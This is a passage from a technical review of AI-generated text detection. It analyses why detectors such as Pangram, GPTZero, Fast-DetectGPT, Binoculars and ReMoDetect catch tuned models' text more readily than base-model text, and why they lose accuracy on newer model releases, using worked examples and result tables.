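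Longer outputs could explain much of the rise in AUROC on instruction following. Asked which soil suits a cactus, the base model answered "Sandy soil is suitable for cactus." The instruction-tuned version wrote two sentences, with details of acidity and compost, and the RLHF version wrote four, adding advice on watering and sunlight. Xu and Zubiaga found that instruction tuning roughly tripled average output length and that RLHF increased it again. Both detectors did better on longer outputs, GPTZero especially. A six-word answer contains little evidence for any detector to use, so AUROC might have risen even if the style had stayed the same. The matched lengths in the study by Anand and colleagues are valuable because they control for this effect.

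Xu and Zubiaga also think that tuned text is easier to detect because it is less varied. The proportion of distinct word sequences in the outputs fell from 0.42 in the base model to 0.24 after instruction tuning and 0.18 after RLHF. But this proportion tends to fall as texts get longer, because common sequences recur, so it does not distinguish repetitive texts from long ones. Their measure of variety in meaning gives this explanation little support. The average similarity between outputs rose from 0.06 in the base model to 0.09 after instruction tuning, then fell to 0.07 after RLHF.

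They suggest that GPTZero did worse than Fast-DetectGPT on question answering because many answers contain code, which was probably less common in GPTZero's training data. That is plausible, but it does not explain why Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC did not rise with tuning on this task.

The training data may be a better explanation. For instruction following, text-davinci-003, a tuned OpenAI model, wrote the example answers, and other language models stood in for human raters. For question answering, people wrote the example answers on Stack Exchange, and other people voted on them. Xu and Zubiaga mention machine-written training text as a possible reason for the rise on instruction following. If that is right, the effect of tuning on detection depends on whether the model is tuned towards human or machine writing. Two tasks are too few to establish this, especially since they also differ in other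 ways.

Another weakness is that, for instruction following, the human texts were experts' answers to biomedical questions, while the machine texts responded to general requests. Some of the difference between the two classes therefore comes from their subjects. The trend across stages is more trustworthy than the individual values because the human texts came from the same source at every stage.

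On this task, the versions of Llama that gave better answers were also easier to detect. A GPT-4-based judge compared each version's answers with those of a much stronger model, and chose the Llama answer 1% of the time for the base model, 9% after instruction tuning and 21% after RLHF.

### A detector trained on base-model text

A commercial detector may flag only 9% of base-model texts because they are almost indistinguishable from human writing or because it does not look for the right differences. Basani and Chen (2025) provide useful evidence in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, because they trained their detector on both base-model and tuned text. The detector, DivEye, uses a scoring model to calculate how surprising each token in a passage is, measured as the negative logarithm of its probability. It then passes nine statistics about these values, such as how much they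 vary and how abruptly they change, to a small classifier trained on labelled texts.

Basani and Chen studied text from eight versions of OLMo 3 7B, including the base model and versions after instruction tuning, DPO and training for step-by-step reasoning. They trained a single detector on human text and three quarters of the texts from all eight versions, then tested it on the remaining quarter. It was 97.33% accurate for the base model and 100% for the versions trained with DPO or for reasoning.

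Basani and Chen conclude that alignment training makes text easier to detect, but the difference may be only four texts. They mention 600 texts, apparently per version, and the 97.33% score matches 146 correct out of 150, a quarter of that number. A difference between four errors and none could easily be due to chance.

The high accuracy on the base model matters more than the small difference. The detector had seen every version in training, so the test measures how well it can tell those versions from human text, not how well it would work on versions it hadn't seen. A detector trained on OLMo 3's base-model text can easily tell it from human text. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector had done nearly as well on GPT-2, another base model.

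Basani and Chen's conditions were probably easier than those of Anand and colleagues. Basani and Chen generated texts under various sampling settings, and base models often fall into loops when a program picks only the most probable tokens. Anand and colleagues used one setting and removed the broken texts. A detector trained on these filtered base-model texts might do worse than 97%, but it seems very unlikely to do as badly as Pangram and GPTZero did.

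### Distinctive text or one-sided training data

There are two possible explanations for why tuned text is easier to detect than base-model text. Tuned text may be intrinsically more distinctive, which would make it easier for any good detector to identify. Or developers may have trained commercial detectors mostly on tuned text, so the detectors learned the style that tuning produces and miss machine text without it.

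Several results suggest that tuned text is more distinctive than base-model text. It was furthest from human text in overlap density, a measure that no detector's training data can have influenced. The classifier that Reinhart and colleagues trained on both kinds of machine text also distinguished tuned text from human text better than it did base-model text. In Xu and Zubiaga's test, the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT, which learns from no labelled examples, rose from 0.68 to 0.91 on instruction following. That last result is weaker than it looks because text length also changed, and because the same detector showed no such advantage on question answering or in the study by Anand and colleagues.

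The little public information about Pangram's training fits the other explanation fairly well. Emi and Spero (2024), who work at the company, describe training it with "synthetic mirrors", machine-written counterparts of human texts. In *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3*, Emi, Spero and Masrour (2025) trained a version for a competition on text from many models and many kinds of prompt. They then added the machine texts it got most wrong in RAID, a public dataset, to the training data and retrained it. RAID includes text by GPT-2, so this version was probably trained on some base-model writing. But customers want to catch text from the chatbots people use, which are tuned, so the company has little reason to collect much text from base models.

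*Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) applied SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a classifier's verdict, to two detectors of machine-written local news. Words from calls to action, such as closing appeals for readers to get involved, pushed the verdict strongly towards "AI". The paper attributes these appeals to instruction tuning. Both detectors classified one synthetic report about a trial as human-written with near certainty. The report was full of specific details and had unusual words such as "airlifted". This is only one text, but it shows that a tuned model's writing can escape detection when it lacks the expected style. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) also used SHAP and concluded that many detectors tell particular collections of text apart rather than reliably identifying machine authorship.

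Both explanations are probably partly true, but greater distinctiveness can't plausibly account for a difference as large as 98.5% against 9.2%. When DivEye was trained on text from both base and tuned versions, its accuracy on the two differed by less than three percentage points. Most of the gap therefore seems to arise because the commercial detectors have learned to flag the style of tuned models more than machine-written text in general.

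Thresholds make the gap in detection rates look larger than the difference in scores. Suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for each kind of text, and its operators set the threshold for an FPR of 1%. A detection rate of 9.2% then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, well above chance, and 98.5% corresponds to an AUROC above 0.999. Pangram's scores may therefore contain some information about base-model text that is lost in its yes-or-no verdicts.

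### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could measure how much each explanation contributes by keeping one detector unchanged and testing it on copies of a single model saved after each stage of training. They would need to know exactly what the detector was trained on, which rules out commercial products. They would also need to keep the prompts, text lengths, sampling settings and human texts the same.

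Suppose researchers train a detector only on human text and text from the base checkpoint, then test it on later checkpoints without retraining it. If tuning exaggerates the features that distinguish base-model text from human text, the detector should catch text from later checkpoints at least as well as it catches base-model text. If detectors mainly recognize the style in their training data, it should catch fewer texts as tuning changes that style. Researchers could also train a second detector whose only machine-written examples come from the final checkpoint, and test it on base-model text. This would show whether learning the tuned style is enough to make a detector miss 90% of base-model texts.

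A detection rate could fall because the detector transfers poorly to tuned text, even if that text is no harder to distinguish from human writing. The researchers should therefore also train a new detector for each checkpoint and test it on other text from that checkpoint. If these new detectors did better at later checkpoints, tuned text would be easier to distinguish from human writing than base-model text. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints would also show whether instruction tuning or preference tuning has the larger effect.

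Xu and Zubiaga came close to this design by running the same two detectors on every stage, but the length of the texts changed and they could not control GPTZero's training data. Basani and Chen already have texts from eight versions of one model and a detector that takes little compute to train. To use this design, they would need to train it on one version at a time instead of all eight together.

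## Why a classifier trained on one model misses its successors

A supervised detector learns only the differences between human and machine text that appear in its training examples. A later model's text may not show those differences, even if it is no closer to human writing overall.

### How developers build a supervised detector

Developers first look for human and machine texts on the same subjects. David gave each model the title of a scientific article, the summary of a BBC news story or a Reddit story prompt, and paired its output with what a person had written.

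They then remove accidental differences between the two sets. David deleted labels such as "Abstract:" and repaired odd characters, because a classifier could otherwise learn to recognise machine text by its formatting. A classifier could also use length, because language models usually write longer answers than people do. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) therefore matched each human answer in its benchmark of detectors with a machine answer whose word count was within 20%.

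The classifier usually starts from an encoder such as RoBERTa, which converts a whole passage into a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version). The developers add an output layer that turns this list into one value for "human" and one for "machine", then train the network on the labelled texts. For each text, the training loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The detection score is the "machine" value minus the "human" value. The developers then set the threshold using human texts that were not in the training set.

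Using any difference that separates the training examples lowers the loss, even if it is a habit peculiar to one release, so this procedure does not favour differences that will last. Once the network assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct labels, the loss is about 0.01 and further training changes little. If a single habit is enough to reach that probability, the network may hardly use the others.

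A classifier can lose accuracy even when only the prompt changes. *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods*, a 2023 paper, describes RoBERTa classifiers trained on ChatGPT's answers to one wording of a request and tested on its answers to another. Classifiers trained on two of the wordings had F1 scores of only 0.64 and 0.79 on answers to a third (F1 is a measure of accuracy that equals 1 when there are no errors). The classifier trained on the third wording did better on answers to the first two, with scores of 0.89 and 0.93. In general, classifiers transferred better when their training texts were closer to human writing, probably because such texts contain fewer obvious signs of machine authorship.

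*Towards a Robust Detection of Language Model Generated Text* (2023) suggests that its detectors may have relied heavily on ChatGPT's didactic way of answering questions. A later model tuned to lecture less could escape such a detector without writing more like a person in any other respect.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose a detector can use two features of a text, such as how often it contains certain favourite words and how long its sentences are. Each feature is scaled so that human texts average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The features vary independently, follow bell curves, and have the same spread in every model's texts as in human texts.

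The old model's texts average 4 on the first feature and 0 on the second, while human texts average 0 on both. The second feature therefore doesn't help tell the two apart, and the best classifier uses only the first. With a threshold of 2.33 on that feature, the detector flags 1% of human texts and about 95% of the old model's.

The developer then releases a new model that uses the favourite words much less but writes far longer sentences, so its texts centre on (1, 4). Its distance from human text is √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.12, slightly more than the old model's 4. But the old detector catches only about 9% of its texts, because their average on the first feature is 1.33 standard deviations below the threshold.

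A retrained detector would combine the features into the score (x₁ + 4x₂)/√17, where x₁ and x₂ are a text's values on them. Human texts still average 0 on this score, with a standard deviation of 1, and the new model's texts average 4.12. With the same threshold of 2.33, the retrained detector catches about 96% of the new model's texts but only about 9% of the old model's. The new model's texts are slightly easier to separate from human texts than the old model's were, but the old detector is almost useless against them.

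A new model also doesn't have to be very different from the old one for the old detector to miss most of its texts. The detector would catch 37% of the texts from a model centred on (2, 0), which is 2 units from the old model, but practically all of those from a model centred on (8, 0), which is twice as far away. The detection rate depends on how far a model's texts lie from human writing in the direction that the detector measures.

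### Transfer between OpenAI and Anthropic releases

David trained separate RoBERTa detectors on text from four OpenAI models and four Anthropic models. The OpenAI texts covered scientific writing, news and fiction, and the Anthropic texts covered scientific writing and fiction. No text was longer than 256 tokens. He tested each detector on text from all four models from the same company, with thresholds set for a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

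| Text written by | Detector trained on GPT-3.5 | Detector trained on GPT-4o | Detector trained on GPT-4.1 | Detector trained on o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 97% | 89% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 92% | 98% | 80% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 57% | 81% | 96% | 96% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 22% | 53% | 75% | 98% |

Every detector caught at least 96% of texts from the model it was trained on. The one trained on GPT-3.5 also worked well on GPT-4o, released over a year later, but caught far fewer texts by the two models from 2025. A shortage of training data can't explain this, because David had about 4,000 labelled texts of each kind of writing for GPT-3.5, five times as many as for o4-mini.

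The time between releases explains only part of the drop in accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in the same month, yet the detector trained on GPT-4.1 missed a quarter of o4-mini's texts. The detector trained on o4-mini caught as many of GPT-4.1's texts as the one trained on GPT-4.1 did.

The two-feature example does not explain this asymmetry. In that example, detectors trained on two models at about the same distance from human text transfer about equally badly both ways. GPT-3.5 and o4-mini are about equally easy to detect with their own detectors, but transfer between them was 22% one way and 56% the other. Real classifiers evidently learn something more complicated than a single direction in feature space.

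The drop was smaller for Anthropic's models. A detector trained on Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, caught 85% of that model's texts and 58% of those by Claude 4 Sonnet, from May 2025. A detector trained on Claude 4 Sonnet caught 48% of Claude 3 Opus's texts. Detectors trained on any one of the three Sonnet models, which were released over eleven months, caught at least 79% of the other two models' texts.

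David concludes that transfer gets worse as the distance between generations grows, and that detectors for new models do better on old models than detectors for old models do on new ones. The OpenAI figures mostly fit these conclusions. In the Anthropic figures, however, the detectors trained on each of the three Sonnet models did worse on Claude 3 Opus than the Opus detector did on those Sonnet models. The large drop also coincides with a change of product line, from Opus to Sonnet, so time may not be the only cause.

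These results do not show how much of the loss comes from preference tuning, because all eight models are preference-tuned and they also differ in size, pretraining data and the amount of reinforcement learning for reasoning. A change in what raters prefer or reward models score highly could shift a model's style as the example describes, but so could any of these other differences.

### Where transfer fails and where it holds

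Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, got a similar result with a very different detector. He studied essays on two public prompts from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and had seven OpenAI models write 200 essays per prompt. His classifiers used only the perplexity of the whole essay and of its individual sentences. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, in this case GPT-2.

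A detector trained on essays from any one of GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 and o3-mini also worked on essays from the other four, with AUROCs above 0.8 and often above 0.9. A detector trained on o4-mini also worked on GPT-5, and vice versa, but detectors trained on one group of models did poorly on the other. Since o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models like o4-mini, reasoning training alone can't account for the split. The test set had only 100 human essays, too few to give a good estimate of performance at a low false positive rate.

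Baidya and colleagues found that a classifier transferred much better to new models. They trained RoBERTa on about 18,000 ChatGPT answers and as many human ones, then tested it on answers by five open models: two versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and TinyLlama. On the same kinds of questions as in training, its AUROC was between 0.976 and 0.993. Changing the source of the questions reduced its performance more than changing the model did.

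A detector with an AUROC this high can still make errors at a strict threshold. The RoBERTa detector would have had to flag 3% of human answers to catch 95% of Llama 3.1's. A similar detector built on BERT, an older encoder, would have had to flag about a third of human answers to catch 95% of the smaller Qwen model's. The five models also date from 2023 and 2024, so the test covers a shorter span of releases than David's.

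Baidya and colleagues also measured how far each model's answers were from ChatGPT's in another encoder's internal representation. Contrary to their expectation, more distant models tended to be easier to detect, and the two Qwen models, which were closest to ChatGPT, caused some of the largest drops in AUROC. The correlations were weak, mostly not statistically significant, and based on only five models. Still, the result would make sense if the Qwen models resembled a milder ChatGPT, like the model at (2, 0) in the example.

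One small experiment suggests that a new generation of model affects a classifier's performance more than a new size does. A simple classifier trained on the larger of two Qwen 2.5 models had an AUROC of 0.94 on the smaller one. The same type of classifier trained on Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.99 on Llama 2 and 0.82 on Llama 3.1. However, the Llama models also differ in size, and two pairs of models are very little evidence.

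Other recent results are mixed. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) reports only slightly lower performance when a detector trained on GPT-4o text is tested on Claude text, or the reverse. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, a classifier trained on one public dataset missed 23% of texts by GPT-5.2, a model absent from its training data. A classifier trained on another dataset missed only 3% of them but did badly on Gemini text, which the first classifier handled well. The test included no human texts, so some of the miss rates may be low because the classifiers tend to label any text as machine-written.

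The largest failures occurred when detectors trained on text from base models had to classify text from tuned models. For *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023), Pu, Zhang and colleagues collected text from 13 models. Eleven were base models, from GPT-1 to the first LLaMA, and two were GPT-4 and text-davinci-003, a tuned version of GPT-3. Every model continued the first 20 tokens of each human text. Detectors built on the encoder ELECTRA averaged about 95% accuracy on text from the model they were trained on.

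A detector trained on all eleven base models was 43% accurate on GPT-4's news texts and 52% accurate on text-davinci-003's. Half of the test texts were human, so an accuracy below 50% means the detector flagged GPT-4's texts less often than people's. When the training data included texts by these two tuned models, accuracy on their texts was 88% and 87%. The detector could therefore learn to distinguish their writing from people's, but training on the base models' texts was not enough.

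OpenAI's GPT-2 detector had the same problem. In *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024), its AUROC averaged about 0.69 on texts by tuned models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The models in these comparisons differ in company, size and year, so tuning is not the only possible cause. *SV-Detect* (2026) describes the reverse failure in detectors trained only on chat models' text, which were competitive on other chat models but weak on base models, much as Pangram and GPTZero were in the comparison by Anand and colleagues.

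However, a detector trained on one model sometimes works on its successors. A detector that Pu and colleagues trained on text-davinci-003 was only about 4 percentage points less accurate on GPT-4's news texts than a detector trained on GPT-4 itself. Detectors trained on smaller models also worked on larger versions of the same model. The one trained on LLaMA 7B was as accurate on LLaMA 13B's texts as the one trained on LLaMA 13B.

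### Retraining on each release

The obvious remedy is to retrain the detector whenever a new model comes out, which does not take much text. To train and test the detector that caught 98% of o4-mini's texts, David used only 400 machine texts for each of the three kinds of writing. The test texts came from the same sources and style of prompt as the training texts, so a detector in everyday use would probably need more varied examples.

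A detector retrained only on the newest model misses some text from older models, which people still use. The o4-mini detector missed 44% of GPT-3.5's texts. Developers therefore have to keep the old examples when they add new ones.

They also can't start until they have access to the new model. The Pangram update that helped with GPT-5.4, for example, came about two months after that model's release. *DACTYL* (2025) recommends that developers monitor a detector continuously after release and look for its weaknesses before others exploit them. It compares the task to detecting automated accounts on social media, where the people who make bots and the people who detect them have been adapting to each other since about 2010.

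Developers may be able to save effort by skipping models that differ mainly in size from those already in the training data. Pu and colleagues trained a detector on 13 models, then removed GPT-4 and LLaMA 13B from its training data and relied on text-davinci-003 and LLaMA 7B to stand in for them. Accuracy fell from 88% to 85% on GPT-4's news texts and did not fall on LLaMA 13B's. Leaving out GPT-4's texts would have saved about $450 at the time. David's results suggest that a stand-in from an earlier generation would be much less reliable today.

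### One detector for many models

Pooled training, which combines text from many models under the single label "machine", works much better than taking a majority vote among separate detectors. When Pu and colleagues trained one detector for each of 13 models and flagged a text only if most of the detectors did, accuracy on GPT-4's news texts was 51%, about the same as guessing. A single detector trained on the combined data reached 88%. Voting probably failed because too few detectors recognised GPT-4's style to form a majority.

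Flagging a text whenever any detector fires would avoid this, but false positives would add up. In the two-feature example, suppose the operators run both the old and the retrained detector and allow each an FPR of 0.5%, which keeps the total at or below 1%. The stricter thresholds reduce the detection rate from 95% to about 92% for the old model and from 96% to about 94% for the new one. With ten such detectors at 0.1% each, the old model's own detector would catch only 82% of its texts. A pooled classifier does not give each model a separate share of the allowed false positives, but it must also cover more kinds of writing without flagging more human-written texts.

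In practice, pooling seems to reduce accuracy only moderately when the threshold is not too strict. On news, the pooled detector by Pu and colleagues averaged 88% accuracy across the 13 models, compared with 94% for detectors specialised in one model. On film reviews, the figures were 94% and 96%. Hao found that a detector trained on all seven OpenAI models could identify text from each of them well, and he recommends this approach.

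David tried pooled training at a much stricter FPR of 0.1%. He switched to DeBERTa, a larger encoder, and added a second stage of training on the hardest cases, which were human texts with machine-like scores and machine texts near the threshold. He trained each detector three times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. The table gives the average share of texts caught, with the worst and best runs in brackets.

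| Text written by | Detector trained on four OpenAI models | Detector trained on all eight models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34% (11–68%) | 36% (5–88%) |
| GPT-4o | 73% (58–95%) | 38% (8–90%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% (27–69%) | 33% (3–78%) |
| o4-mini | 51% (36–67%) | 30% (4–67%) |

These averages combine training runs with very different results. For each of the eight models, the best run of the eight-model detector caught between 67% and 90% of texts, while neither of the other runs caught more than 21%. David attributes the instability to the small training sets, the short texts and the sensitivity of the second training stage. A developer who trained such a detector only once could get a good one or a nearly useless one.

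Three runs are too few to support David's conclusion that mixing the two companies' models makes detection harder. The average for GPT-4o fell from 73% to 38%, but given the spread between runs, the drop is only about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. His results also can't show how much worse a pooled detector does than specialised ones, because he tested the specialised detectors with a different encoder and at an FPR of 1%.

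The pooled detector looks much better at a looser threshold. To catch 90% of texts by any one of the eight models, it needed an average FPR of only 0.5% to 0.6%. David found these thresholds afterwards using the machine texts, so an operator could not have set them in advance. Still, they suggest that the instability mainly involves the few highest-scoring human texts, which determine the threshold at an FPR of 0.1%.

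The training data for all of these pooled detectors included text from the models used to test them. The detectors may do no better on a model outside the pool than the one trained on eleven base models did on GPT-4.

### Reward models as detectors

Some researchers have looked for a feature that text from all tuned models shares, so that a detector would not need examples from each model. One candidate is a high score on a reward model. If preference tuning trains models towards answers that earn a high reward, their text should score higher than text by people, even when the models' particular habits differ.

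Lee and colleagues tested this idea with a publicly available reward model. Without further training, it ranked GPT-4's texts above human ones fairly often, with an average AUROC of 0.79 over three kinds of writing. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 17% of GPT-4's texts.

They then trained the reward model to prefer machine text even more strongly. The training data consisted of answers to the same questions by people and by ChatGPT, along with human answers that Llama 3 had partly rewritten. For each pair of human and ChatGPT answers, the loss was −log σ(r(machine) − r(human)), where r is the reward and σ converts a difference in reward into a probability of preference. They also trained the model to score the partly rewritten answers between the other two kinds. To keep the model from forgetting what it had learned, they penalised changes to its scores on its original training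 data.

The resulting detector, ReMoDetect, had an AUROC of 0.98 on GPT-4's texts and caught 77% of them at an FPR of 1%. It also did well on models whose texts were not in its training data, with an AUROC of 0.99 for Claude 3 Opus. Gemini Pro was an exception at 0.82, so the shared feature varied in strength even among the models of 2024.

It is unclear how much of this success comes from preference tuning. Most of the detection rate came from training on labelled human and machine texts, as in any supervised detector. ReMoDetect also had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on a version of OLMo that had been instruction-tuned but not preference-tuned. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because instruction data already reflects human preferences. The detector may also have learned features of ChatGPT's style that many instruction-tuned models share.

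ReMoDetect did less well in a later test. In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran it on DetectRL, a benchmark that includes paraphrased and otherwise altered texts. It averaged 86 out of 100 on a score that combines AUROC and F1. The reward model it was built from scored 69, and two other reward models scored 49 and 38. On texts by four language models, those two had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.46, so they gave machine text no higher reward than human text. This fits Peng and colleagues' finding that reward models differ in which constructions they favour. A high score from one reward model is therefore not a reliable sign of preference tuning in general.

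Liu and colleagues propose doing without a separate reward model. Let p and p_ref be the probabilities that a tuned model and its base model assign to a text. Rearranging the formula for ideal preference tuning gives the reward as β log(p/p_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. If the detector leaves out the prompt, that term is the same for every text, and β only changes the scale, so the score is log(p/p_ref). A high score means tuning made the text more probable.

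This method needs no labelled examples. On the benchmark, it averaged 92 with the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, 77 with those of Gemma 2 2B, and 70 with those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The Llama pair did especially well on text by Llama 2 70B, with an AUROC of 0.99, which suggests that the score partly reflects what tuning does in one family of models. The benchmark uses text from four language models that date from 2023, so its results don't show whether either method would work on the later releases that David's classifiers missed.

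## How zero-shot detectors work and why they miss newer models

Unlike a classifier, a zero-shot detector needs no examples of a new model's writing, but its scores depend on a scoring model that is often several years old. If a new model favours wording that the scoring model gives a low probability, the detector can misclassify its text as human-written.

### Perplexity

The simplest zero-shot statistic is perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for the scoring model to predict:

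PPL(x) = exp(−(1/N) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_N)])

Here x is a text of N tokens, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the scoring model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the tokens were as hard to predict as a random pick from four equally likely options.

Suppose a scoring model reads two sentences, "We saw two birds" and "They spotted several gulls", and treats each word as one token. At every position, it gives one token a probability of 1/2 and two others 1/4 each. The first sentence always uses the most likely token, so its perplexity is 2, while the second always uses a token with probability 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. A detector that flags any text with a perplexity below 3 would flag only the first sentence.

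Baidya and colleagues report that older open models such as GPT-2 and GPT-Neo give systematically lower perplexity to machine text than to human text, which they attribute to overlap in training data. The pattern does not hold everywhere. In *DetectAnyLLM*, Fu, Guo and Li (2025) tested detectors on text by 17 models, most of them commercial systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With GPT-Neo as the scoring model, average log-probability, which ranks texts exactly as perplexity does, was no better than guessing on newly written articles, with an AUROC of 0.49.

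Perplexity also depends on the subject of a text. *DACTYL* gives the example of a prompt that combines "capybara" with "astrophysicist". The words rarely occur together, so the resulting text has a high perplexity and a detector may attribute it to a person. In every prompt, Fu and colleagues asked for a randomly chosen style, such as poetic or journalistic. This may have had a similar effect.

### The curvature score of DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT

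DetectGPT corrects for the subject by comparing a text with altered versions of itself:

d(x) = log f(x) − average of log f(x̃)

Here f(x) is the probability that the scoring model gives to the whole text, and x̃ is a version in which another model has replaced some of the words. Language models tend to choose probable tokens, so replacing words usually makes their text less probable, and d is positive. People choose improbable words more often, and a replacement is often more probable than the original, so d tends to be lower for human text. Researchers call this score probability curvature because it shows whether a text lies near a peak, where almost any change reduces its probability.

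The method is slow because the scoring model has to process every altered version separately. In *HLPD*, Dai, Jiang and Deng (2025) timed DetectGPT at 111 seconds per 1,000 words and its successor, Fast-DetectGPT, at 0.72 seconds.

Fast-DetectGPT leaves the text as it is and considers which other tokens could have appeared at each position:

d(x) = (log f(x) − μ) / σ

If every token were replaced with a random draw from a sampling model's probabilities, given the original tokens before it, the log-probability that the scoring model gives to the set of draws would have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Since the preceding tokens never change, the detector can compute both after running each model over the text once.

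In the example, suppose a single model both samples and scores the tokens. In base 2, a token with probability 1/2 has a log-probability of −1, and one with probability 1/4 has −2. The log-probability of a randomly drawn token averages −1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For four tokens, μ is therefore −6 and σ is √4 × 0.5 = 1. The sentence about birds has a log-probability of −4, so it scores (−4 + 6)/1 = 2. The sentence about gulls has a log-probability of −8 and scores −2.

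### Binoculars

Binoculars also compares how predictable a text is with how predictable it could have been, but it divides instead of subtracting:

B(x) = log PPL(x) / log X-PPL(x)

The numerator is the log-perplexity of the text under a model M₁. The denominator is the log of the cross-perplexity, which uses a second, closely related model M₂. To calculate the denominator, the detector computes −Σ M₁(v) log M₂(v) at each position and averages over positions. The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and M₁(v) and M₂(v) are the probabilities the two models give to v. The average measures how improbable a random draw from M₁ would be under M₂.

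A low ratio indicates machine text. An odd subject, such as a capybara astrophysicist, makes the next token harder to predict. This raises both the numerator and the denominator, and much of the subject's effect on the ratio therefore cancels out. If both models gave the probabilities in the example, the denominator would be 1.5, and the ratio would be 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67 for the birds and 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33 for the gulls.

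By default, Binoculars uses Falcon-7B, an open base model from 2023, and its instruction-tuned version. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of social media posts about disasters, also runs Fast-DetectGPT with such pairs. So a detector may already use a tuned model for part of its score, but that model's style reflects its own developer and year.

### How tuning can make text less predictable

All of these detectors assume that machine text is unusually predictable to the scoring model, but machine authorship alone doesn't make it so. A base model learns to match the probabilities of human text, so on ordinary human text the observed log-probability should be close to the expected one on average, and the Fast-DetectGPT score close to zero. Text sampled at random from the scoring model would also score about zero, because μ is the expected log-probability of such samples. Text scores clearly above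 zero only if its writer picks the scoring model's likelier tokens more often than their probabilities imply.

Tuning concentrates a model's probability on answers that earn a high reward. If the scoring model also gives those answers a high probability, the text becomes easier to detect. That may be why Fast-DetectGPT's performance improved after each stage of tuning when Xu and Zubiaga tested it on instruction following.

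But raters may also reward wording that the scoring model rates as unlikely. Suppose tuning leads a new model to write "They spotted several gulls" almost every time. The sentence is then highly predictable under the new model, but the old scoring model still gives it a score of −2. A few such wordings can outweigh a lot of ordinary text. In the example, each use of the most likely token puts the log-probability 0.5 above its expected value. A word that the new model often uses but the scoring model gives a probability of 1% would put it about 5 below, cancelling out ten uses of the most likely token.

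Zero-shot detectors work better when the scoring model more closely matches the model that wrote the text. *kNNProxy* (2026) describes a way to bring a scoring model's probabilities closer to those of the text's source. This raised the average AUROC of Binoculars from 0.974 to 0.990, which means it ranked 1.0% of human–machine pairs wrongly instead of 2.6%. The method also improved Fast-DetectGPT. The choice of scoring model can matter even more. On the benchmark that Liu and colleagues used for their reward-based detector, the best of the other zero-shot detectors scored 88 out of 100 with Llama 3.2 1B and its tuned version, but 78 with the corresponding Gemma 2 pair.

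### Detection across 29 model versions

*EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 detectors on 29 versions of models from seven families. For each version, it compared 150 machine texts with 150 human texts in each of five categories: news articles, stories, biomedical answers, social media posts and peer reviews. The zero-shot detectors used GPT-J and GPT-Neo, two base models from 2021. The table gives average AUROCs for Fast-DetectGPT and for RADAR, a supervised detector trained alongside a model that rewrites text to evade detection.

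| Model version | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o (latest version tested) | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 0.77 | 0.76 |
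| Qwen 1.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Fast-DetectGPT lost the most accuracy between the two Haiku models. It also lost 10 points between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same name, so a detector's operators might not know that the model had changed.

Newer models were not always harder to detect. Fast-DetectGPT did about equally well on successive versions of GPT-4 and slightly better on newer Qwen models of the same size. It also did better on Llama 3.2 than on earlier Llama models, but this improvement is harder to interpret because the Llama 3.2 models are also smaller. Its AUROC fell from 0.89 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.88 on Llama 3.3 of the same size.

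Most of these changes are too large to come from chance variation in the machine texts. When Yu and colleagues generated new texts from three of the models, Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC changed by at most 0.012. But here too, preference tuning is only one of the things that may differ between versions.

The other detectors had a similar record. For each detector and model family, Yu and colleagues computed a score that is roughly the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, from a reference version. By this measure, all 14 detectors did worse on later or larger Claude models than on Claude 3 Haiku, while 12 of the 14 improved on the Llama 3 family.

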